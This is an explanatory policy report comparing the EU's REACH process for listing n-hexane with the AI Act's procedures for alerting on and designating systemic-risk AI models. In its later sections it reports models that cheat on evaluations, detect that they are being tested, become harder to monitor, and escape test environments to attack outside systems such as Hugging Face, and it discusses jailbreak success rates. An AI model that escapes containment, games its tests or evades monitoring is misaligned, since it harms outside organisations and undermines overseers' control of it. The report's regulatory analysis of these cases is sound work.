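EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights* (2025) reports that the committee agreed to identify n-hexane as a substance of very high concern. It is the first neurotoxic substance listed for equivalent concern. The stated ground follows the two parts of Article 57(f). According to EUROGIP's *Two new substances recognized as substances of very high concern* (2026), there is scientific evidence that n-hexane's neurotoxicity probably has serious effects on human health, and the concern is equivalent to that for the hazards in points (a) to (e).

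The first part was easy to support after the 2022 review. The second is more debatable if one applies the six factors that Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger used:

| Factor | Evidence on n-hexane | Supports equivalence? |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The worst cases had weakness in all four limbs | Yes |
| Irreversibility | 83.3% of patients in one study recovered fully within 12 months of their exposure ending | Only in part |
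| Delay | Nearly half of Chang's printers had nerve damage without symptoms | Yes, though the delay is usually shorter than for cancer |
| Quality of life | Many patients were young; the workers in Wang's study had an average age of 26 | Yes |
| Cost to society | Most of the studies recorded medical effects, not costs | Unclear |
| Safe concentration | Germany used a no-effect level in its risk calculation | No |

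The best argument against listing is that about five in six patients fully recovered within a year by avoiding the cause, which few people would expect of cancer patients. But the rest had not fully recovered by then, and people recover only if someone finds the cause and ends the exposure. There may be a safe level, but this counts for less because the German calculation suggests that ordinary consumers may exceed it. The committee agreed to the listing even though this evidence was already public, so it seems that a harm doesn't have to match cancer on every factor.

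Without Article 57(f), n-hexane would have stayed off the Candidate List, since Germany had concluded in 2024 that it met none of the other grounds. PRIO is a Swedish government tool that helps companies find chemicals to phase out. n-Hexane also meets none of PRIO's own phase-out criteria and now counts as a phase-out substance only because of the EU listing, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026).

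### What makes the burden manageable

Proving that a chemical is hazardous is slow, but authorities start with several advantages, the first of which is standard tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes methods that specify, for example, how long laboratories should expose animals and what they should examine. CLP sets guidance values for the results, so assessors can compare a new substance's results with a fixed number. Listing is harder where standard methods are missing, which is why Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger expected immune toxicants to be more difficult to list than nerve toxicants.

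Chemicals also stay the same. The n-hexane that the printers Wang studied breathed in the 1980s is the same molecule sold today, so the committee could combine studies from different factories and decades. Commercial products complicate this somewhat, because companies register pure n-hexane in quantities of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, but technical hexane, a mixture rich in n-hexane, in quantities of 100,000 to 1,000,000 tonnes. Authorities can set concentration limits for mixtures, because a laboratory can measure how much n-hexane a solvent contains.

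Finally, companies have a legal duty to supply data, and regulators can demand more. This duty was not decisive for n-hexane, because the strongest evidence came from published studies of workers who had already fallen ill. But most chemicals have no such history, and nobody should want to wait for people to fall ill. National authorities needed more data on about half of the suspect substances they screened by hand. For those substances, it may be impossible to write a dossier unless regulators can make companies run tests.

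## What must be shown to flag an AI model

The scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect" a problem to warn the AI Office about a model. The evidence may still be hard to find, because the company that built the model holds most of the information about it.

### The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act service desk, the panel may send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

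- the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- the model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classing it as a model with systemic risk

The Act does not define "concrete identifiable risk", but the words suggest some limits. The panel would have to name a danger, such as break-ins at hospital computer networks, and connect it to one model, so a general worry that AI helps criminals would not be concrete. A fault that affected only one town's benefits office is unlikely to be a risk at Union level. The model can be any size, but it must be general-purpose.

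The other ground is about which tier a model belongs in. Article 51 has two conditions: high-impact capabilities, and a Commission decision that the model is equivalent. The panel cannot literally suspect that a model meets the second condition, so it would have to argue that the Commission ought to make that decision.

Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported in mid-2026 that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On a strict reading, such models never meet this definition, even if they can do what made the leading models worrying a few months earlier. By contrast, whether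 a chemical is a carcinogen does not depend on how it compares with other chemicals.

Article 52 of the Act mentions designation only after an alert about a concrete risk, though one would expect it to follow an alert about the model's tier instead. This probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after reading any alert, and Article 51 mentions alerts without limiting them to one ground. Still, a careful panel would argue both grounds whenever the evidence allowed.

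### Suspicion and proof

Listing a chemical for equivalent concern requires evidence of "probable" serious effects. Suspected harm to fertility was not enough to list n-hexane, but the AI panel can send an alert on evidence of roughly that strength.

The Act does not set a probability for "reason to suspect", but people can have good reason to suspect something that is less likely than not. If tests suggested a one-in-five chance that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, few scientists would say it probably could, but many would think the possibility worth investigating.

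The nearest equivalent in chemicals law is the start of a substance evaluation, such as Germany's evaluation of n-hexane, which checks whether initial concerns are justified. An alert likewise prompts the AI Office to investigate. A low standard is reasonable because an alert places no new duty on the provider, and the Commission has to make its own case before it designates a model. A weak alert would mainly waste officials' time, although it could also hurt a company's reputation if it became public.

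An alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- a point of contact at the provider
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel thinks relevant, including information it has gathered itself

Unlike a government preparing the second part of an Annex XV dossier, the panel does not have to describe the market, the model's uses or the possible alternatives, so an alert could be quite short. The AI Office can ask for more information before it treats an alert as complete. The European Commission's implementing regulation also allows the panel to correct or withdraw an alert after sending it.

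### The compute threshold

The easiest way to show that a model belongs in the upper tier is to show that its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. Exceeding this threshold triggers the presumption in Article 51. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and any computation used to generate artificial training data.

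A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the law in force still had the original figure.

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a standard formula:

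training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the model afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

One worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines put its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula's result and is less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

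Now take a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is 10% below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. It would apply if the developer had used about 17 trillion tokens, or if fine-tuning and synthetic data had added more than 10^24 FLOP to the total. The developer has records of these figures, but an outsider may be guessing. If the outsider's estimate of the training data could be off by 20% either way, the true total could be anywhere from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only those parameters, and developers do not always publish that number.

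An outsider who knows nothing about the model's design can still roughly estimate its training compute if they know the size of the data centre and the length of the training run. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of AI chip, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 in about 24 days. Such an estimate would be too rough to settle a case as close as the 100-billion-parameter model. If its developer did stop at 9 × 10^24, an alert about its tier would have to rest on what the model can do or how widely people use it.

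### Models below the line

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. Outsiders can check some of these criteria much more easily than others.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What outside scientists can usually find out |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Usually public for downloadable models, often secret for closed ones |
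| Quality or size of the training data | Sometimes a token count, rarely a full description |
| Training compute, or its likely cost, duration or energy use | An estimate, unless the developer gives a figure |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Visible to anyone who uses the model |
| Results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its adaptability and the tools it can use | Open to testing by anyone with access, though safeguards may get in the way |
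| Reach in the EU market | Little, unless the company announces its customer numbers |
| Number of registered end-users | Little, unless the company announces the figure |

The Commission is supposed to make an overall assessment. The criteria have no weights or passing score, so they leave as much room for disagreement as the six factors that Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger proposed for chemicals.

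Reach is the only criterion with a fixed number. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only one criterion, and the Commission can still decide not to designate the model. The count also works badly for downloadable models, which businesses can run without registering. Such a model could be in use across Europe with hardly any registered users.

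Counting a model's users departs from the chemical procedure, because the number of users is a kind of exposure, and REACH leaves exposure out when authorities identify a substance of very high concern. An ordinary model could qualify because thousands of companies depend on it. This makes sense, since the same fault could then appear in all their products at once. A model's status can also change when it gains customers, even if the model itself stays the same.

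For the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the panel would probably start with capability, because its members could test the model themselves but would need the company's help to count its customers.

### Is training compute a good measure?

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that training compute may quickly become a poor guide to risk. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. Their main example is distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one to perform about as well with a fraction of the resources. A distilled model could have worrying abilities and stay far below 10^25 operations. They also warn that companies and officials will focus on counting operations, or on gaming the count, instead of on the risks.

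In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to regulating models and would rather regulate uses. The same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, and the harms depend on the use. Regulators who target the model itself must rely mostly on technical properties such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm.

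Training compute also does not measure what happens after training. AISI found that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can solve harder problems when evaluators let them use more computing power during a test. The same model may therefore be more dangerous when used by someone who can afford to run it for longer.

Supporters of the threshold answer that compute is an objective measure that outsiders can verify and regulators can apply early in a model's life. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. Supporters see the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

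The supporters have the better argument as long as the threshold remains only a filter. The Commission can add a model that falls below it, and a provider can argue that a model above it should be left out. Meyers and colleagues point out that adding a model is easier than removing one, which suggests that the legislators worried most about missing a dangerous model. Distilled models are a serious problem for the threshold, but the panel could alert the Commission to them if someone notices them first.

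### What evidence scientists could use

The n-hexane studies were strong evidence because the workers had already been harmed. The closest AI equivalent is a serious incident report, which upper-tier providers must send to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI told the Office that its models had escaped from a test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

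Meyers and colleagues point out that a provider whose model is below the systemic-risk tier has no duty to report serious incidents, even if people die. If the panel suspects that a small model belongs in that tier, it may therefore have no incident reports to support its case.

Developers also publish their own test results, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. They know their models best, but they also decide what to measure and how to score it. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a test task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This cautious choice avoids underestimating the model's abilities. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour.

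The same card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such an admission is useful to the panel because a company has little reason to invent problems with its own safety measures. Claims about impressive abilities need more scrutiny because they can also serve as advertising, and reassuring results need the most scrutiny.

Independent evaluators have less of a stake in the result, but they depend on developers for early access. Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena. Another question is who counts as independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have the right expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations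 discussed a possible scoring system for outside evaluators.

Even a good evaluation is harder to interpret than a toxicity test. Wang and colleagues explain that a system built for one task has an obvious target to test against, a limited range of inputs, and reproducible results. General-purpose models lack all three, and their benchmark tasks often have little in common with the work people give them.

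There is also no official number to compare AI test results with. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major AI framework puts a figure on acceptable risk. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Chemical assessors could compare the animal tests on n-hexane with a guidance value. For AI, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of a set of hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but there is no official threshold for judging whether 39% is too high.

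### An example: the Zero Energy test

A December 2026 evaluation shows what the panel might do with this kind of evidence. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks, to test whether models can carry out an attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

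AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small number, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, so the true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

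The result fits an alert about a model's tier very well. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, and here a model beat a recent leading one at a long task that required autonomy, which Annex XIII mentions. Such an alert would probably be pointless for GPT-6.2 Astra, because a leading model would normally have crossed the compute threshold already and its developer would have notified the Commission. The same result from the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be a strong reason for an alert.

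The test is weaker evidence of a concrete risk at Union level. It shows that the models can break into a network of this kind, but the panel would also want to know whether criminals could get them to break into real networks in Europe. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now. That may be enough for suspicion, but several doubts would remain.

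Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had warned after its April tests that its ranges were easier targets than real networks, partly because they lacked some security features. Zero Energy is more realistic, but a company with an alert security team could be harder to attack. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model did not solve any challenge in the most difficult group. But a test can also understate what a model can do. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger computing budget.

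AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means the test measures hazard, like a study of n-hexane that ignores whether the drum is sealed. In ordinary use, GPT-6 Astra refuses many requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

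A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets 8.5% of attempts through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors users. But refusals can also depend on small changes in wording, which switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time in research cited by Levy and Perl. Safeguards would offer even less protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove many of them.

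The last doubt is whether the model recognised that it was being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a sealed test environment that worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do, which makes a reassuring result less convincing. This doubt matters less for Zero Energy, because a model cannot break into a network without the skills to do so.

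A model can cheat on a test, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test so that it appears to have beaten the network's security. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July. Evaluators have to read the records of each run to rule out cheating, so an alert based on a test should state whether they did.

### Getting information from the company

Many of these doubts would be easier to settle with the developer's internal records. Chemical companies have a legal duty to supply data, but the AI panel has to ask for what it needs. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand information from a provider on the panel's behalf if the request is well supported and access is necessary and proportionate. The implementing regulation sets out the steps:

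1. EU officials, in consultation with the chair, appoint a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, authorises the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets. It can refuse, but must give the panel its reasons.
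5. If the Office agrees, the Commission may send the demand. The provider must answer and can face a fine for false, incomplete or misleading information.
6. Before seeing the material, the rapporteur promises to use it only for the stated purpose and explains how to keep it safe. The Office can still refuse access on security grounds.

Appointment as rapporteur could be the first obstacle. Any member can start preparing an alert, but this does not make that member a rapporteur. A scientist who suspects a problem may need officials to appoint them before they can ask colleagues to support a request. The scientist must also explain exactly which documents are necessary, which is difficult without knowing what the company has.

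Even if the company supplied its records, only the rapporteur and the official contributors, normally two, could see them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to vote for it without seeing the records. They would have to trust their colleagues' account, which the duty of confidentiality could limit.

Some of this caution is justified. A developer's files may contain details of security weaknesses or instructions that would help an attacker, and giving them to 60 people would increase the chance of a leak. The AI Office also has to report its decisions on requests to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents national governments, so it cannot refuse every request without the Board knowing.

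Because the standard for an alert is low, the panel can rely on public evidence and leave the Commission to obtain the rest. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code, and appoint panel members to carry out the tests. Authorities usually gather the data on a chemical before they write a proposal, whereas the panel can raise a suspicion about an AI model before the data has been gathered.

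Expert-triggered designation works best for models that outsiders can already test. If a company uses a model only internally, or a danger shows up only in the company's records, the expert panel may never learn enough to suspect anything. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". Officials working inside the companies could notice such dangers without waiting for an alert.

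## How decisions are made and how long they take

If everyone keeps to the deadlines, ECHA can list a chemical within about four and a half months of receiving the dossier, though governments can spend years on a chemical before they file one. The AI Office has two weeks to respond to a qualified alert, but in that time it only has to decide whether to look into the alert.

### From dossier to listing

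Article 59 of REACH, in the text on reachonline.eu's *Article 59*, sets a maximum time for each step:

| Step | Time allowed | Total so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECHA circulates the dossier to the other governments | 30 days | 30 days |
| Governments and ECHA comment | 60 days | 90 days |
| ECHA refers a contested dossier to the Member State Committee | 15 days | 105 days |
| The committee seeks unanimous agreement | 30 days | 135 days |

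According to ECHA's *Working procedures of the Member State Committee* (2021), anyone may comment for 45 days, and national authorities then get 15 more.

If nobody comments on a government's dossier, ECHA must list the substance, so anyone who disagrees has to speak up. A weak dossier could succeed, but only if every other government and the whole industry ignored it for weeks.

Article 59 refers simply to "comments". ECHA counts only those that bear on whether the substance meets the test in Article 57. Its working procedures describe several kinds of comment that do not send a case to the committee:

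- support for the proposal that adds no new science
- an objection with no references or scientific reasons
- information about uses, exposure or alternatives
- a suggestion that authorities use a different law

A company that comments only that a listing would hurt its business therefore cannot force the committee to debate the listing. The committee's job at this stage is to decide whether the substance meets the criteria in Article 57, and a comment about sales is not relevant to that decision. ECHA keeps such comments for later, when it considers which candidates to recommend for the Authorisation List. Article 59 could, however, be read as requiring a referral after any comment.

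Opponents with new evidence are in a much better position, because a single comment that challenges the scientific case is enough for a referral. The committee's chair decides whether to refer the proposal. After a referral, members are not supposed to raise new points. They work from the dossier, the comments and the government's replies.

The committee settles easy cases, such as carcinogens that the EU has already classified, by written vote. Each member can vote yes or no, abstain, or ask the chair to stop the vote and hold a meeting. A member who votes no has to give reasons, which should concern the science or the legal basis. The chair normally calls a meeting when someone has submitted new scientific information against the proposal.

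At the meeting, the government that filed the dossier presents it and answers questions. Observers from accredited organisations, which can include industry and campaign groups, may contribute unless the session is closed. If members are close to agreement, a small group can redraft the disputed wording while the meeting continues. Much of this process is designed to help all members agree within 30 days.

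The process ran on time for the solvent n-hexane. ECHA opened the proposal for comments on 1 September 2025, which gave the committee until mid-December, and the committee agreed that month. ECHA added n-hexane to the Candidate List on 4 February 2026, 156 days after comments opened. Bisphenol AF did not go through the committee, which spared the authorities a debate, but it was listed on the same day as n-hexane.

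### When governments disagree

The committee can settle a case only by unanimous vote, so one member can stop it from doing so, but cannot prevent the listing. If members disagree, ECHA's staff write up the majority's view as the committee's opinion, the dissenters explain their reasons in writing, and the whole file goes to the Commission.

The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, so the draft may come up to seven and a half months after the government filed its dossier. Representatives of the national governments vote on the draft in the REACH Committee, a separate body from the Member State Committee. The vote does not have to be unanimous, and Article 59 sets no deadline for it. Sweden's proposal on hexamethylene diacrylate, the skin allergen, took this longer route.

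A government that wants to protect a manufacturer can therefore delay a listing by several months by withholding its agreement, and suppliers have none of the listing's duties in the meantime. Withholding agreement also moves the decision from a committee that discusses hazards to one where ministries vote. The veto is still limited, because a member that expects to lose the later vote may do better by negotiating the listing's wording while the committee still needs its agreement.

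A company will struggle to present a unanimous listing as the project of one overzealous country, because every government's appointee has accepted the evidence.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept most of Article 59 but removed the committee. Under *Title VII Authorisation*, the British version of this part of REACH, the agency considers the comments and decides by itself within 45 days of the end of the consultation. The EU also allows 45 days after the comment period, 15 for the referral and 30 for the committee. Removing the committee therefore saves time only in disputed cases, which in the EU go to a second round at the Commission.

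### The years before and after

The EU listed n-hexane about fourteen years after Germany began evaluating it in 2012, and the public part of the SVHC procedure took only five months of that time. The best evidence, the 1986 study of print workers, was already 26 years old when the evaluation began.

Fourteen years is probably not typical, since n-hexane had to qualify on the ground of equivalent concern. A government can move much faster when the EU has already classified a substance as a carcinogen, because the dossier only has to cite that decision. But the classification also takes time. Ireland had only announced a classification proposal for tetrafluoroethylene by the end of the year after screening began.

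There is another wait after listing. Article 59 sets no date by which a candidate must move to the Authorisation List, and some never do. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, issued in October 2024, it usually takes many years to bring a substance of very high concern under the authorisation rules. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about how EU institutions do their work.)

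Companies can keep using a substance even after it is added to the Authorisation List, until a cut-off called the "sunset date". To continue beyond that date, they must apply for permission at least 18 months before it. If they apply on time, they may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, even if the sunset date has passed.

### The Ombudsman's findings on delay

The Ombudsman's best-known findings on REACH concern this last stage, in which companies ask for permission to keep using a substance, rather than how long it takes to list one.

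ECHA's two scientific committees give their opinions on a company's application, and the Commission then has three months to draft a decision. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average. In the Commission's figures from February 2024, 38 of 189 completed cases (20%) ended within a year of the committees' opinions. The other 151 took longer, up to 54 months, and 31 further cases had been open for more than 18 months.

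If a company applied on the last permitted day and its case then took 54 months after the committees' opinions, it would have gone on using the substance for three years after the sunset date, plus the time the committees took to give their opinions.

The Commission gave several reasons for the delays. Its environment and industry departments share the work and have to agree. Applications arrived in large batches and often lacked information. The Commission also put cases on hold while it waited for the EU courts to rule on how strict it had to be.

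O'Reilly's staff inspected the files of 12 applications, and she did not accept these explanations. She argued that the Commission has to organise its departments to meet legal deadlines, and that lawsuits are an ordinary part of its work. Her main criticism was that when applications were incomplete, the Commission often asked for more information while the company carried on using the substance. Companies have to prove that they qualify for permission, so she argued that the Commission should refuse applications that lack the evidence. She warned that some applicants might be exploiting this practice by submitting applications with too little information.

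The European Ombudsman called the delays in authorising chemicals maladministration and recommended that the Commission meet the three-month deadline and quickly reject applications that contained too little information. In its reply of 31 January 2025, the Commission denied that it had been lenient with companies and pointed first to a large rise in the number of applications, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*. It also offered to publish fuller minutes of the REACH Committee's meetings. The Ombudsman closed the case in June 2025, concluding that the Commission had failed to deal with the delays (*Commission fails to address delays in the authorisation procedure for chemicals*, 2025).

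These figures do not show that contested listings are equally slow. But some of the same causes of delay probably apply, because the same REACH Committee votes on contested listings and the same two Commission departments are responsible for REACH files.

The legal effect of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. A substance goes onto the list if nobody comments on the proposed listing in time, but it stays in use if the Commission is late with an authorisation decision.

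### What the AI Office does with an alert

Once a majority of the panel has sent a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks to process it. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Office must either close the alert or launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, such as a demand for information or an evaluation of the model.

The two weeks run from the day the Office receives a "complete" alert. At any time before it decides, the Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert then does not count as complete until the answer arrives. On the plain wording, a question restarts the two weeks instead of pausing them. If the Office asks a question on day 13 and the panel takes three weeks to reply, the decision could come 48 days after the alert. The regulation does not limit how many times the Office can ask.

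Some questions will be reasonable, since an alert can be short and may rest on tests that officials need to understand. But an office could also ask questions just to put off an awkward decision, without breaking the rule.

The panel may also need a lot of time before it sends an alert. If it wants a company's internal records, the AI Office has two weeks to process the request, again counted from the day the request is complete, and the provider then needs time to answer. A well-documented alert could easily take longer to prepare than the Office takes to deal with it.

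Before launching a measure, the Office must inform the national governments' representatives on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, but it does not need their approval. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and did not expect to meet again until early March, according to Uuk. The rules do not require the Office to wait for a meeting, so a written notice is presumably enough. If the Office did have to wait, it would miss its two-week deadline for most alerts.

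National governments have far less say in designating an AI model than in listing a chemical. One government's appointee can take the decision on a proposed listing away from the Member State Committee, while the members of the AI Board can only learn what the AI Office is about to do.

The Office is never obliged to act on an alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one. The Office does not have to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing the panel's request for a company's records. It also does not have to tell the Board about an alert it closes without taking any measure, so national governments might never hear of a warning from 31 scientists if the Office disagreed with them.

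If the Office launches a measure, the panel's secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

It also sets no consequence for missing the two-week deadline. If the Office does nothing, the model stays on the market under the same rules as before. Under Article 59, by contrast, a chemical goes onto the list if nobody responds to the dossier.

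The Office's small staff is a practical argument for giving it this much freedom. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If every alert led automatically to a full evaluation, a few weak ones could occupy much of the 36-person evaluation unit while a more dangerous model went unexamined. This supports letting the Office choose which alerts to pursue, but not letting it close one without giving reasons, which an official could write down in perhaps a day.

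### Investigation and designation

The AI Office investigates what a model can do or whether its provider has followed the rules. A designation determines only the model's tier.

| | Investigation after an alert | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 90 to 93 | Article 52 |
| Who decides | The AI Office decides whether to start; the Commission holds the formal powers | The Commission |
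| Deadline | Two weeks to start or close; none for finishing | None |
| Role of the AI Board | The Office must inform it first | None in Article 52 |
| Is the Commission obliged to act? | No | No |

The two-week rule applies only to investigations. The implementing regulation requires the Office either to take measures under Articles 91 to 93 or to close the alert, and does not mention designation under Article 52. Read literally, the regulation would require the Office to close the alert even if it already had all the evidence it needed, after which the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative. In practice the Office would more likely begin with a request for information, because the Commission needs facts about the model's size, abilities and users before it can apply the criteria in Annex XIII. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes designation as a possible result of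 an alert.

Article 52(4) oddly refers to alerts about concrete risks (ground (a) in Article 90(1)) but not to alerts about a model's tier (ground (b)).

The reference looks like a mistake, but it is still in the European Commission's version of the Act as of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments. It also appears in Algolia's *Article 52b*, an earlier draft that the search company put online. That draft already points to ground (a) but identifies the article on alerts by its title instead of its number, so late renumbering cannot be the cause. The drafters could still have chosen the wrong letter at the start.

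Recital 113 also suggests a mistake. In the copy in law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act (*Recital 113*), the purpose of alerts is to make the AI Office aware of models "that should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk, which describes ground (b) almost exactly.

The text can make sense as it stands. Article 52(1) separately allows the Commission to designate a model with systemic risks when the provider has failed to notify the Commission. If the panel discovered that a company had secretly trained a model above the compute threshold, it could send an alert on ground (b), and the Commission could designate the model under Article 52(1). Article 52(4) would then be for models that do not meet the standard test but pose a concrete danger.

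This reading has a gap. Suppose the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, performs as well as the leading models, but nobody can yet point to a concrete risk. An alert about its capabilities would fall under ground (b), and its compute would have given the provider no reason to notify anyone. The Commission would probably have to designate the model on its own initiative, so the reference is more likely to give a company's lawyers an argument than to keep a model out of the upper tier.

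### The containment incidents of 2026

The first serious test of these procedures began before the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. In July, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had reached the internet from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

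Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews.

By then the UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already assessed the OpenAI incident. This panel of 40 experts is separate from the EU's, although Yoshua Bengio sits on both. It released its assessment on 21 September and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused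 to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

An assessment like this would give the EU panel a good starting point for an alert. It concerns a real breach of a company's systems, so the panel would not have to guess whether a test result would apply outside the test. The panel would still have to show that the danger was concrete at Union level and link it to a particular model.

The EU panel held its special meeting on 9 October, 18 days after the UN assessment. The agenda covered the incidents, how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, opened the meeting. Constantin reports that she told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide and covered, among other topics, whether companies run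 their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

According to Uuk, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the panel contributed questions after the meeting, also covered reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this concern on 9 October, but the public accounts do not show which questions came from its members.

When the panel met again on 23 November, the AI Office briefed it on these first enforcement actions. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

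In mid-October, before that answer, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the Commission as investigating the two companies. Both descriptions can be accurate, because officials were gathering evidence but had not opened formal proceedings. Some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing, since it exempts research. This may be one reason for the Commission's caution.

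### Has the panel sent an alert?

Neither the European Commission nor the panel had announced a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the November meeting describes the panel's questions to the companies in some detail but does not mention an alert, though one about the same incidents would have been an obvious thing to include.

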